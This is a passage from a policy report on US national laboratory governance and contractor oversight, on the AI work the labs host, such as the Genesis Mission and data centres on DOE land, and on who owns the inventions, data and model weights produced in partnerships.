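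### What the official reviews found

The major reviews of the national laboratories since the 1990s largely agree that federal officials supervise the contractors too closely and in the wrong way. They agree less on other questions. More than fifty commissions, panels and studies examined the laboratories in the four decades before 2015, and *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the result as "a mountain of incompatible recommendations". The studies disagreed about what the laboratories should do after the Cold War and who should own them.

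The most radical review came from a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of the electronics company Motorola. According to AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995), its 23 members spent ten months studying ten laboratories and made a point of talking to people who worked there. *The Governance and Organization Issue*, the management chapter of the task force's report, concluded that "Government ownership and operation of these laboratories does not work well." By "operation" the task force meant that the department had taken over so many decisions that the contractors no longer really ran the sites. An appendix gave about forty anecdotes of excessive supervision.

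Galvin's task force wanted to put most of the laboratories into one or more nonprofit corporations, with trustees appointed by the President. The Energy Department would buy research from the corporations at an agreed price and let them decide how to do it. The weapons laboratories could stay out. The task force expected the laboratories to become 20 to 50% more effective, but this was closer to a guess than an estimate. It relied on a rule of thumb from private industry and on asking people at the laboratories how much the change would save, which produced answers from 10 to 50%. Congress never created the corporations, so the prediction was never tested.

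Eighteen years later, the National Research Council found similar problems at the weapons laboratories. Scientists were spending more and more time getting approval for tasks such as buying office supplies, working from home or taking a laboratory computer off the site. The committee called the laboratories' relationship with NNSA increasingly "dysfunctional". Many people at Los Alamos and Livermore blamed these problems on the change from the University of California to for-profit joint companies. But Sandia had the same problems, and its contractor had not changed since 1993, so the committee concluded that the new contracts were not the main cause.

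In 2014 a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, examined NNSA and its contractors for Congress. In *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine and Mies (2014) told senators that American nuclear weapons still worked as a deterrent, but they were concerned about management. According to the National Academies' *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019), the panel's final report identified five systemic problems. These included a lack of sustained attention from national leaders and two overlapping headquarters staffs, in the department and NNSA, that blurred who was responsible for what. The panel warned that these failings put the whole enterprise at risk in the long term.

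The 2015 commission was the broadest of these reviews. Glauthier and colleagues visited all seventeen laboratories, interviewed staff at more than a hundred offices and heard 85 witnesses. They blamed both sides. Laboratories concealed problems from the department and started new programmes without telling it, and the department responded with more milestones, narrower budgets and more instructions. Each side's behaviour reinforced the other's. The commission suggested that each laboratory agree a plan of under ten pages with the department every year and then be free to carry it out.

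These reviews are less independent of one another than they look. Augustine served on both the 2014 panel and the 2015 commission, and he had run Lockheed Martin while it held the Sandia contract. The commission also included Charles Elachi, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Wanda Austin, the head of another federally funded research centre. Such people know the system well, but they are more likely than most to think that contractors deserve more freedom. The reviews also relied heavily on interviews, which makes them good evidence that people in the system found the supervision wasteful but weaker evidence of how much it cost.

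The recommendations have been hard to carry out. Congress set up a panel at the National Academies in 2016 to follow NNSA's reforms, and two years later the National Academies still listed "wasteful and ineffective transactional oversight" among their concerns, meaning oversight that checks individual actions, such as a purchase or a trip, instead of judging results. The laboratories handle plutonium, state secrets and public money, and a single accident or scandal involving any of them can lead to years of extra checks. Officials would have the same incentives to add checks at a site developing frontier AI.

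### The complaint from the auditors

Federal auditors have often made the opposite complaint, that the department supervises its contractors too little. In 1990 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the department's contract management on its High Risk List, which covers government activities especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement. GAO found that weak oversight of contractors had exposed the department to all three. At the time, the department spent about 90% of its budget on contracts and large construction projects.

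GAO has since narrowed the listing. In January 2009 it removed the Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, because the office's management had improved. It later limited the listing further, to contracts and to projects of more than $750 million at NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up contaminated nuclear sites. In August 2026 the department's oversight of contractors was still on the list.

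The cleanup programme costs by far the most. GAO (2026) reports that the remaining work at fifteen sites could take until 2100 and cost $641 billion to $840 billion. The cleanup office spends about 95% of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts. Few companies can do this work, and GAO has reported concern that the lack of competition makes it hard to tell whether prices are fair. But the department chose other types of contract for most of its cleanup sites, so their overruns are weak evidence of how well contractors run laboratories.

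NNSA is a better test, and its record is mixed. Its laboratories usually get high ratings for science and weapons work, but its large construction projects often run late and over budget. The Office of Science uses the same type of contract and has been off the high-risk list since 2009. The difference probably has more to do with what the two offices build than with who employs the scientists. A plutonium plant needs unusual safety systems, tight security and untested designs. An AI data centre is much more like an ordinary commercial building, though strict security requirements could make it slower and more expensive to build.

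The complaints of too much supervision and too little can both be right. Officials can check every purchase order and still miss a construction project going badly wrong. Glauthier's commission wanted the department to have fewer checks but more capable staff, with better technical training and more time spent at the laboratories. Since then, the department has lost many of the people who would do the checking. Its staff shrank by more than 3,500 in 2025, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025). A cut that large will reduce supervision, but it will not by itself improve the supervision that remains.

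### Why Britain took two laboratories back

Britain adopted contractor operation in the 1990s and later abandoned it at two laboratories. A private consortium took over the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and builds British nuclear warheads, in 1993. A second consortium replaced it in 2000 and eventually consisted of Lockheed Martin, the engineering company Jacobs and the outsourcing company Serco. Its contract was due to run until 2025, but in November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the contract early. The ministry has owned the company that employs the staff since July 2021.

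The ministry said it wanted a simpler relationship and more flexibility. It had also run into serious trouble with construction. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported in 2020 that a new warhead assembly plant would cost £1.8 billion, up from £734 million, and open about six years late. The office put much of the blame on the ministry, which had let building start before the design was ready and had signed contracts that left most of the financial risk with the taxpayer. Public ownership removed the contractor's profit but did not in itself improve the ministry's planning of construction projects.

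The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, returned to government control more quietly. Serco ran it from 1995 until the end of 2014, when the government took over the operating company. Ministers wanted closer ties with universities and chose Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. Many American laboratories already have such ties because universities help run them. Britain's difficulty may therefore have come partly from its choice of contractor.

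In 2013 the British government also considered handing a contractor the whole of Defence Equipment and Support, the organisation that buys equipment for the armed forces. Two groups of companies competed, but one withdrew in November. The defence secretary, Philip Hammond, dropped the plan in December because he did not want to go ahead with a single bidder. He kept the organisation in government but freed it from some civil service rules on pay and hiring.

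The failed competition of 2013 may be the most useful of these cases for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies can train frontier models. If most of them declined to bid, the government would be negotiating with whoever was left. Hammond's alternative is also relevant, because a government that wants a contractor mainly for its ability to pay market salaries could try changing its own pay rules first.

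### Good science, but no fair comparison

The contractor-run laboratories have an impressive scientific record. Glauthier and colleagues count more than sixty affiliated Nobel laureates and seventeen new chemical elements, and report that drug companies have used the laboratories' X-ray machines in testing nearly all the new medicines of the previous twenty years. But "affiliated" is a loose term, and prizes often reward work from decades earlier. More importantly, the laboratories had billions of dollars a year and machines that few other institutions could afford, so they would probably have produced much good science under almost any competent management.

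A fair test would compare similar laboratories run by contractors and by federal employees, but federal employees run only one of the Energy Department's laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The commission judged that it had not consistently matched the best of the others, and suggested that the department consider hiring a contractor for the laboratory's research. But only about 10% of the laboratory's money supported its own research. The rest went elsewhere or paid for managing programmes, which left its director less time for science. Its research also improved markedly during a partnership with nearby universities, while it was still under federal management, so a lack of university partners may have held it back.

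Government-run laboratories outside the department can do outstanding work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, is staffed by federal employees, and four of its physicists won shares of Nobel prizes between 1997 and 2012. But the institute has no nuclear weapons programme and much less hazardous material, so its costs and safety record are not comparable with those of Los Alamos.

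The effect of changing operators at Los Alamos and Livermore is hard to isolate, even though such a change leaves the same scientists in the same buildings, because several other things changed at once. The fees rose, employees lost their status as university staff, and the government had to put $30 million into the pension funds at each laboratory. Los Alamos also began paying a state tax from which the university had been exempt, and Livermore laid people off. The National Research Council put the effect on the two laboratories' budgets at around $100 million a year. Livermore's director thought the change had added $130 million to overheads there, while the council's committee estimated $70 million. Staff turnover at Livermore peaked at about 5% a year and soon fell again, and the committee found no clear damage to the science.

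## What AI work do government laboratories already host?

The contractors that run the national laboratories already work with most of the leading AI companies. Laboratory scientists use models that the companies trained elsewhere and do some research with the companies. The Energy Department has also offered companies land for data centres, but none of the announced projects is due to open before 2028. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any company trains a frontier model at one of the department's sites.

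### Finished models at Los Alamos and elsewhere

In January 2025 Los Alamos announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its newest supercomputer, Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado would then move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. People at the national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, such as designing new materials and developing algorithms for quantum computers.

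Most customers use models like these over the internet, sending their questions to computers that the AI company owns or rents. Weapons scientists cannot send classified data to a company this way, so Los Alamos needed a copy of the model on its own machine. This created a risk for OpenAI, because its weights would sit on a government computer run by Triad, the laboratory's operating contractor.

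Having a copy of the model gives the government only limited control. Los Alamos can run the model without OpenAI watching, but did not help train it. The copy also goes out of date as AI companies release better models every few months, and Los Alamos depends on OpenAI for each new version.

Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and assessed how well an earlier model, o1, could reason. It now uses the company's products for national security research, and a laboratory that relies on one supplier might be slow to criticise it. An AI company that ran the laboratory and tested its rivals' models would have a more serious conflict of interest.

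Other laboratories have mostly bought access to models as an online service. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Livermore would make Claude available to up to 10,000 of its staff. In December 2025 Google offered scientists at all seventeen laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans. The weights stay on computers the companies choose, so the laboratories are ordinary customers and do not host these models.

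### Private data centres on Energy Department land

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified sixteen of its sites where companies might build data centres quickly. That July it picked four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The department asked for proposals at all four in the autumn of 2025, but its largest project so far is at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio.

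At Idaho, the department planned to negotiate a land lease covering the life of the project and expected the developer to manage without direct government funding, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Applicants could also discuss supplying the government with power or computing.

The table shows the status of each site. A gigawatt (GW) can power about 750,000 homes, according to a rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

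| Site | Developer | Planned data centre | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW | OpenAI plans to lease about 8 GW; first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Developer selected in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | Department turned down all proposals for now |
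| Idaho | None announced by July 2026 | Not settled | Department had expected to choose by December 2025 |

Portsmouth is the only one of these projects with a frontier AI company as its announced tenant. In March 2026 SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, presented its plans for the site, which once housed a uranium enrichment plant. In August OpenAI said it would lease most of the campus. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres and that OpenAI's lease will run for twenty years. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI would be the tenant of a private company, which would lease at least some of the land from the government.

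OpenAI's project is the best-known case of a frontier company on an Energy Department site, but its first buildings may stand on private land next to the site. SB Energy has options to buy a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant, and its permit applications place several data centres there. Private land may be quicker to build on because the federal land is still undergoing a long cleanup of radioactive and other contamination.

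The department held a groundbreaking ceremony at Portsmouth in March, but on 18 November Pike County (2026), where the site lies, still described construction as "expected to begin in 2026". That day the county published proposed terms for up to seventeen data centre buildings. SB Energy would pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion over time in return for a fifteen-year property tax exemption on each building. The county was still asking for public comments and had no definitive agreement with the company.

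At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield would develop and run the data centre, and the power company NextEra Energy would build and own a gas plant and batteries to supply it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and names no AI company as a tenant. Kentucky's regulators still had to approve the power contract. Cleanup of the old enrichment plant is due to continue until 2065, more than thirty years after the data centre is complete.

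Amentum, the engineering contractor chosen at Savannah River, also has no announced AI tenant. NNSA, the weapons agency that oversees the project, picked the company through a competition. Amentum would start with gas power and later switch to advanced nuclear reactors. The lease would be phased, so the company would presumably take on the site in stages.

Oak Ridge has dropped out for now, despite its obvious attractions. The department offered two tracts there, one of them partly on the site of K-25, the wartime uranium plant, and companies submitted proposals by the deadline of 1 December 2025. In August 2026 a department spokesman told Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department was turning the proposals down for now to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data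 centres at Oak Ridge later. His answer implies that the leases at the other two sites were still unfinished.

These projects are good evidence that private developers want the department's land and grid connections, but they tell us little about intellectual property because no frontier company has yet worked at any of the sites and the parties were still negotiating the leases. Newsday (2026) reports that the department expects Portsmouth to support research in fusion energy, quantum computing and national security, so it may want more than rent from the projects.

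### Shared computers at Argonne and Oak Ridge

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that it would acquire four AI supercomputers in partnership with their manufacturers. Two are for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where the partners are Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. The larger, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The other, Equinox, is to have 10,000, and the department planned to open it in the first half of 2026.

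Solstice would be very large by the standards of government science. Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer on which GE Aerospace simulated its engine, has about 38,000 older AI chips. The AI company xAI opened its first big data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, also older than Blackwell. A computer the size of Solstice could therefore train a model that would have been at or near the frontier quite recently, though the leading companies have kept building since.

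Oak Ridge's two machines, Lux and Discovery, use chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. The Department of Energy planned to start using Lux in early 2026 and to receive Discovery, a successor to Frontier, in 2028. AMD put the total public and private investment in the two machines at about $1 billion.

The department has normally bought its large computers through competitions that can take years. For Oak Ridge, an official said that companies would instead supply the computers and the capital, the department would house the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Industry is also to invest in the Argonne machines and use part of their capacity. The announcements gave no percentage shares for either laboratory.

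The split matters a good deal for frontier AI. If the companies may use their share only for joint research, these machines are like the laboratories' existing user facilities, but funded in a new way. Oracle's business, however, is renting out computers. If it could rent its share of Solstice to an AI company, the department would be hosting private AI development much as a landlord does. The AI company could train a commercial model inside a national laboratory as Oracle's customer, perhaps without signing a research agreement with the laboratory.

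Sharing a machine like this also makes the laboratory a partner of the chip supplier. Argonne would have Nvidia's chips and Oak Ridge AMD's for years, which partly protects the department from depending on one company. AI companies would have less choice, however, because software written for one maker's chips often needs a lot of work to run well on the other's.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, now covers most of the laboratories' work with AI companies. In July 2025, a few months before the programme began, Congress funded similar work through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. The act gave the department $150 million for "transformational artificial intelligence models", available until the end of September 2026.

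The law required the department to have its laboratories work with companies to clean and organise scientific data for training AI models. It also required the department to start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering, and to offer models to researchers through the American Science Cloud, the shared computing platform. Congress was thus funding models that many scientists could use, which is nearly the opposite of letting a company develop a model and keep it.

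President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its practical core is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect several things that scientists now have to find separately:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing, with enough capacity for "large-scale model training";
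- scientific data, including companies' proprietary data where the law and their agreements allow it;
- AI models for particular sciences, and AI agents that can plan experiments and carry out routine research tasks;
- robotic laboratories and production equipment that AI systems can direct.

The order gave the Energy Secretary sixty days to list at least twenty scientific challenges and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The department has since unveiled the platform. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the programme's overall goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade. That will be very hard to check because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity.

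The order calls for models in particular fields, such as materials or fusion, and does not tell the department to build a general-purpose model that would compete with Claude or Gemini. Private companies participate as collaborators through joint research contracts, user facilities and other agreements. The order leaves the ownership of inventions and the protection of trade secrets to policies that the department had to write.

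In December 2025 the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Such a memorandum records what two parties hope to do together and usually commits neither to much. The list shows that almost every leading American AI developer was willing to work with the laboratories, but it gives little evidence of the terms any of them would accept for its most valuable secrets.

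The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies, universities and laboratories into working groups. TechWerx runs the consortium and helps the department work with outside organisations. Membership grew from about 40 in July to about 70 by late November. Joining a working group is a much smaller step for an AI company than moving researchers and unreleased models into a laboratory.

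Most of the research goes to teams. The department offered $293 million in a competition for Genesis projects and required every large team to include a private partner. In the summer of 2026 it announced an initial 278 awards. More companies took part than universities, laboratories or nonprofits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). If the whole $293 million went to these teams, the average award would be about $1 million, which can pay for several scientists for a year or two but is far too little to train a frontier model.

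Two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead thirteen of the Genesis Mission projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath (2026) in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. The projects are close to the laboratories' ordinary work and use AI as a tool.

### Who is paying for Genesis?

Officials often describe the Genesis Mission with sums in the billions, but little of this is new cash from Congress. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, gives most of the latest figures:

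| Source | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Law of July 2025 | $150 million | Cash from Congress, available until September 2026 |
| About 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Commitments by the agencies |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models, tokens and other support |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Cash for the department's AI and quantum office, rejected by both chambers |
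| Senate draft for 2027 | Up to about $467.8 million | Cash for Genesis work in three offices, not yet law |

Most of the $2.5 billion total that Wilkinson reports from industry comes from pledges that the White House announced on 8 October 2026, when eleven partners promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million or so. The department had already announced more than $800 million in partner commitments in July. The two announcements add up to more than Wilkinson's total, so they must overlap or count different things.

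A billion dollars in credits is worth less than a billion dollars in cash. The laboratories cannot use credits to pay staff or repair buildings, and a company can value the credits at its normal prices even if the computing costs it much less to provide. The companies also have a commercial reason to be generous, because a scientist who builds a research project around one company's tools will probably keep paying for them when the credits run out.

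Credits are also mostly the reverse of hosting, because a laboratory that spends them will often be running public research on a company's computers. The pledges therefore show how much AI companies want government scientists as users, but they are weak evidence that the companies want to bring their own work to government sites.

The agencies' $5 billion is public money, but Congress has not made a new appropriation of that size. Agencies can spend only what Congress gives them, and the executive order repeatedly makes its plans subject to available funds. At the end of November, Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget for Genesis. The department was running on a temporary measure at 2026 spending levels, due to expire on 11 December. The Senate committee's draft would give Genesis less than 40% of what the White House had requested for its AI and quantum office alone, though the two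 cover different sets of offices.

Researchers understandably worry about their own budgets. If an agency promises money to Genesis without a larger total budget, it has to spend less on something else or count existing work towards the promise. Press reports have accused the office of Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and director of the Genesis Mission, of diverting research funds to the programme. Gil disputed these reports in an interview with Zhang.

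Gil agrees that the programme is short of money. He told Wilkinson that this keeps it from having the impact it should, and he called Congress his highest priority. Both sides could be partly right about the diversion. A fusion project that adds an AI model and joins Genesis may keep the same scientists and most of the same aims, while a project with no use for AI could lose its funding. The best test would be to compare what each research office spent on work outside Genesis before and after the programme began. The $5 billion total doesn't show whether money was diverted, because it combines new projects with work the agencies were already planning.

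Gil describes Genesis as a decade-long project, but Congress funds it a year at a time and has already rejected one large request. A company that relied on the programme's computers would therefore face the same risk from yearly budgets as an operating contractor.

### Does any company train a frontier model at a government site?

No American company is publicly known to develop frontier models at a government laboratory. OpenAI has installed finished models at Los Alamos and plans to rent data centres at or near Portsmouth from 2028. Anthropic, Google and others supply models and credits to the laboratories. The Genesis Mission is developing models for science, mostly through teams in which a company is one of several partners.

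A European case comes somewhat closer. In its 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, a small language model, the French AI company Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, for computing resources. Leonardo's arrangement resembles a GOCO laboratory because a European Union body owns the computer and Cineca, a consortium made up largely of Italian universities, runs it. But in the paper Mistral also thanked a private cloud provider and did not say how much of the work it did on each system. Mistral also published the model's weights, so it did not need Leonardo's operators to keep them secret.

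The leading American companies have had little reason to go further. They can pay for much larger computers than the government has offered them, and in their own data centres they do not have to negotiate over who may see their work. The shortage of electricity could change this, since the department's old uranium sites can offer power more readily than anything else. Portsmouth is the most likely place for this to happen first. If OpenAI trains a frontier model there on federal land, the building and computers will be privately owned, and the government will mainly be a landlord.

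## Who owns the inventions, data and models that come out?

A company that works at a national laboratory can normally keep the intellectual property it brings and own what its employees invent there. The government receives a licence to use the inventions and often gains rights to the data. Ownership of trained models is harder to determine, because Congress and the Energy Department wrote most of the rules for patents, reports and ordinary software. Under the standard terms, an AI company would probably keep more rights to a new model if it paid to use the laboratory than if it operated the laboratory.

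### What an operating contractor can own

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small firms keep title to inventions they make with federal money. At first agencies could deny this right to the operators of government-owned laboratories, but in 1984 Congress limited that exception to inventions from the nuclear weapons and naval reactor programmes, at sites that mainly do such work. Stanford can therefore own the patent on an instrument that its staff at SLAC design with government money.

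The leading AI companies are too big to count as small firms, which generally have no more than 500 employees. Most agencies give large companies similar rights under presidential policy. At the Energy Department, however, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a 1974 law on non-nuclear energy research give the government title to a large company's inventions unless the department waives it. A company can ask for a waiver in advance, covering everything it invents under a contract, or for a single invention after making it. The department considers, among other things, what share of the cost the company is paying, and usually expects at least 20% for an advance waiver. It has also issued class waivers for whole types of agreement, so companies don't have to apply one by one.

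An industrial company that operates a laboratory can get an advance waiver too. But operators generally have to spend the royalties on research, education and technology transfer at the laboratory, which makes the patents less valuable to them. Under Bayh-Dole, nonprofit operators must also pay the Treasury 15% of any net royalties above 5% of the laboratory's annual budget, or above $50 million at a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year.

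The rules for data are much less favourable to operators. Under the department's standard clause, the government owns the technical data and software that a laboratory first produces under its contract. The operator can ask for permission to claim copyright in software and sell licences, but the government keeps broad rights to use it. The July 2026 *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, also applies this clause to the laboratory's work on Genesis Mission projects, alongside any rights in its approved agreements with partners.

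If OpenAI ran a laboratory and trained a model there with contract money, the government would probably own the weights from the start, just as it would own the chips. OpenAI would have to negotiate special terms to avoid this.

### What the government keeps

When a contractor keeps title to an invention, the government still gets a permanent, free licence to use it or have others use it on the government's behalf. Suppose Anthropic patented a training method it had invented with federal money. The Energy Department could pay Google to use the method in a government project, and Anthropic would receive no royalty. Google would need Anthropic's permission to use the method in its own products. The licence would not require Anthropic to hand over its code or the unpatented know-how that makes the method work well.

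Agencies also have march-in rights, which let them make the owner license an invention to someone else on reasonable terms. They can do this for four reasons:

- the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use;
- the owner is not meeting a health or safety need;
- the owner is not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations;
- the owner or a licensee has not kept to the rule on manufacturing in the United States.

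No agency used march-in rights in the first forty years of the Bayh-Dole Act, despite several petitions over drug prices. These rights would give the government little influence over an AI company, because they apply to patentable inventions and the company's weights are usually trade secrets.

Bayh-Dole's own manufacturing rule is fairly narrow. A company with an exclusive licence to use or sell an invention in the United States must make the product substantially there. In June 2021 the Energy Department adopted a stricter rule for its own contracts, which binds the invention's owner and everyone who receives rights in it. An owner that breaks the rule can lose title to every invention made under the agreement, without compensation. The rule is harder to apply to AI than to batteries, because it is unclear whether training a model counts as manufacturing it, or whether running a copy in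 a data centre in Ireland counts as manufacturing it again.

### Four routes for an outside company

A company can work with a laboratory in several ways without running it. The table gives the usual terms, which the parties can sometimes change.

| Route | Who pays | Who owns inventions | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Each side covers its own costs, or the company pays some of the laboratory's | Each side owns its own | The company's existing secrets, with no time limit; results for up to five years |
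| Paid work by the laboratory | The company, in full | Usually the company, even if laboratory staff are the inventors | The company's data and usually the results, with no fixed limit |
| Proprietary use of a user facility | The company, in full | The company owns its employees' inventions | The company's data and results, with no fixed limit |
| Genesis other transaction agreement | The department and the company | Each side owns its own | The company's existing secrets; new data for about five years |

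**CRADAs.** Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in 1986 for laboratories with federal staff and extended it to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. The laboratory can contribute people, equipment and computer time, but not money. The company gets the option to negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory employees' inventions in an agreed field. The government keeps its free licence to both sides' inventions.

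The five-year limit on secrecy applies only to results. If a company brings a trade secret into the project, the laboratory must protect it for as long as it remains a secret. Information the project produces can be withheld from the public for up to five years after it is developed, if it would have been a trade secret had a company produced it. Without this rule, anyone could request the laboratory's results under the Freedom of Information Act. Fermilab's contract cites the same law and sets the same five-year maximum for its Genesis subcontractors, unless the department authorises something else.

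Few customers would now pay for a frontier model from December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The five-year limit therefore matters less for models than for training methods and carefully cleaned data, which a company may reuse in one model after another.

A company can also hire a laboratory to do research for it, in what the department calls a strategic partnership project. The company pays the full cost and can usually take title to the inventions, although the government normally keeps its licence. The laboratory may not compete directly with private firms, so an AI company probably could not hire Oak Ridge just for the kind of computing Amazon sells.

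At **user facilities**, the company's own researchers use the laboratory's machine. Access is usually free if they publish their results, but a company that wants to keep them secret pays the full cost. It normally has to remove its data before the agreement ends, because the government may gain unlimited rights to anything left behind. An AI company would have to avoid leaving partly trained weights on the laboratory's disks.

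Proprietary use probably protects a new model best, but the company gets only machine time and some technical support, with no automatic right to the laboratory's data or its scientists' ideas. The laboratories also allocate most of the time on their largest computers to public research, and training a frontier model could occupy one of these computers for months.

The Bayh-Dole Act covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, but not other transaction agreements, so the Department of Energy can negotiate patent terms more freely in them. The Genesis Mission uses other transaction agreements, and its template agreements are the department's most detailed published attempt to settle who owns AI model weights.

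### How the Genesis agreements work

A company in a Genesis project can be subject to two sets of terms. It signs an other transaction agreement with the Department of Energy, which has one appendix on patents and another on data. If it works with a national laboratory, it also signs a "bridge agreement" with the laboratory's operator, usually along with a data use agreement that covers the models. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), revised on 2 July, contains templates for all of these.

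According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a first-phase team receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and a second-phase team could receive about $6 million to $15 million over three years. The companies in a team can together receive up to about a fifth of the requested budget. A funded company must pay at least 20% of the cost of its part of the research. For demonstrations and commercial applications, at least half of the total cost must come from non-federal sources. A company can also join without receiving funding if it contributes ideas.

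### Background property and new inventions

Each party keeps the models, data and code it already owned, known as its background property. It gives everyone else on the project a free, revocable licence to use this property for the project only. When the project ends, the others must stop using it unless they sign a new licence. A company could therefore let laboratory scientists work with its base model, the general-purpose model it starts from, without giving them a permanent right to it.

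The company has to be more careful with anything it delivers to the department. It can label existing trade secrets as "limited rights" data, which the government may use internally and show to certain contractors and research institutions in confidence. If it delivers data without an authorised label, the government gets unlimited rights, including the right to distribute copies to the public. A company that uses the wrong label has at least 30 days to correct it, but the data clause sets no such period for adding a missing one.

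The company, whatever its size, can keep title to its new inventions, so OpenAI or Google does not need to seek a separate waiver. The government's free licence explicitly covers use in the American Science Cloud (the shared computing platform) and in AI models the department distributes to scientists.

The patent terms could cause trouble for an AI company because they cover any invention that the company either conceived or "first actually reduced to practice" (roughly, first made to work) in the project. If a company thought of a training method a year earlier but first got it working on a Genesis project, the government would receive a licence to it. The company would have to keep its private experiments quite strictly separate from the project's to prevent this.

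The company must report each invention to the department, normally within two months of an employee's written disclosure. It then has two years to decide whether to keep title and another year to apply for a patent. If it decides against either step, the department can demand title. AI companies often prefer to keep their training methods secret, but under these terms a company that made a patentable discovery during the project could not rely on keeping it secret.

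### Data and models

The department offers open and proprietary versions of the data terms. Under the open version, the government gets unlimited rights to everything the company delivers. The matching bridge agreement requires the parties to release under an open-source licence the data, code, architecture and weights they generate, and forbids them to exchange anything they consider proprietary. An AI company could not sensibly bring a secret base model into such a project.

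Under the proprietary version, the company can label the data it prepares and the models it creates as protected. The data use agreement sets the period at five years, after which the government has unlimited rights to what the company delivered. Each party owns what it develops alone, and they jointly own what they develop together. For a fine-tuned model, meaning an existing model that someone has trained further on particular data, the parties choose among three arrangements:

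- **Developer owns the weights.** Whoever does the further training owns the result, subject to the licence on the base model.
- **Joint ownership.** The company and the laboratory own the new weights together, again subject to any licences they need for background property.
- **Split ownership.** The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the particular task. Each lets the other use its share for the project and for government purposes.

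An AI company would presumably insist on the first arrangement and on doing the training itself. The split looks least suitable for a frontier developer, because it guards its training code almost as closely as its weights. Code it already owned would remain background property, but the parties could easily disagree about who owns improvements made during the project.

Who can distribute the model depends on the deployment licence the parties choose, as well as on who owns it. If the company deploys the model, the department and the laboratory keep a permanent right to use, change and distribute it, but they agree not to distribute non-public parts outside the government until two years after the project ends. If the laboratory's operator deploys it, the company can keep using the model but cannot distribute it, except to its own support contractors in confidence. A company that wants to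 sell the model would need the first kind of licence.

The two-year promise seems to weaken the five-year protection. If a team finishes a model in the last month of a three-year project, the protected label should keep the weights inside the government and its contractors for about five more years. But the data use agreement makes an exception for the deployment licence, under which the department could distribute the weights after two years. The company's agreement with the department contains no such exception, so the company's lawyers would want to settle which document prevails.

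The terms also require the company, for two years after the project, to get the department's permission before giving foreign-owned or foreign-controlled organisations access to non-public data or rights to its inventions. Free licences to the general public are exempt. A company could therefore publish its model weights for anyone to download, but might need permission to supply them to a British customer.

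If the project creates a model, the company must also provide it to scientists through the American Science Cloud. The cloud could run the model and return only its answers, so the company would not have to let scientists download the weights. The template leaves the details of deployment to each negotiation, and those details may matter more to the company than formal ownership.

### What changed between March and July

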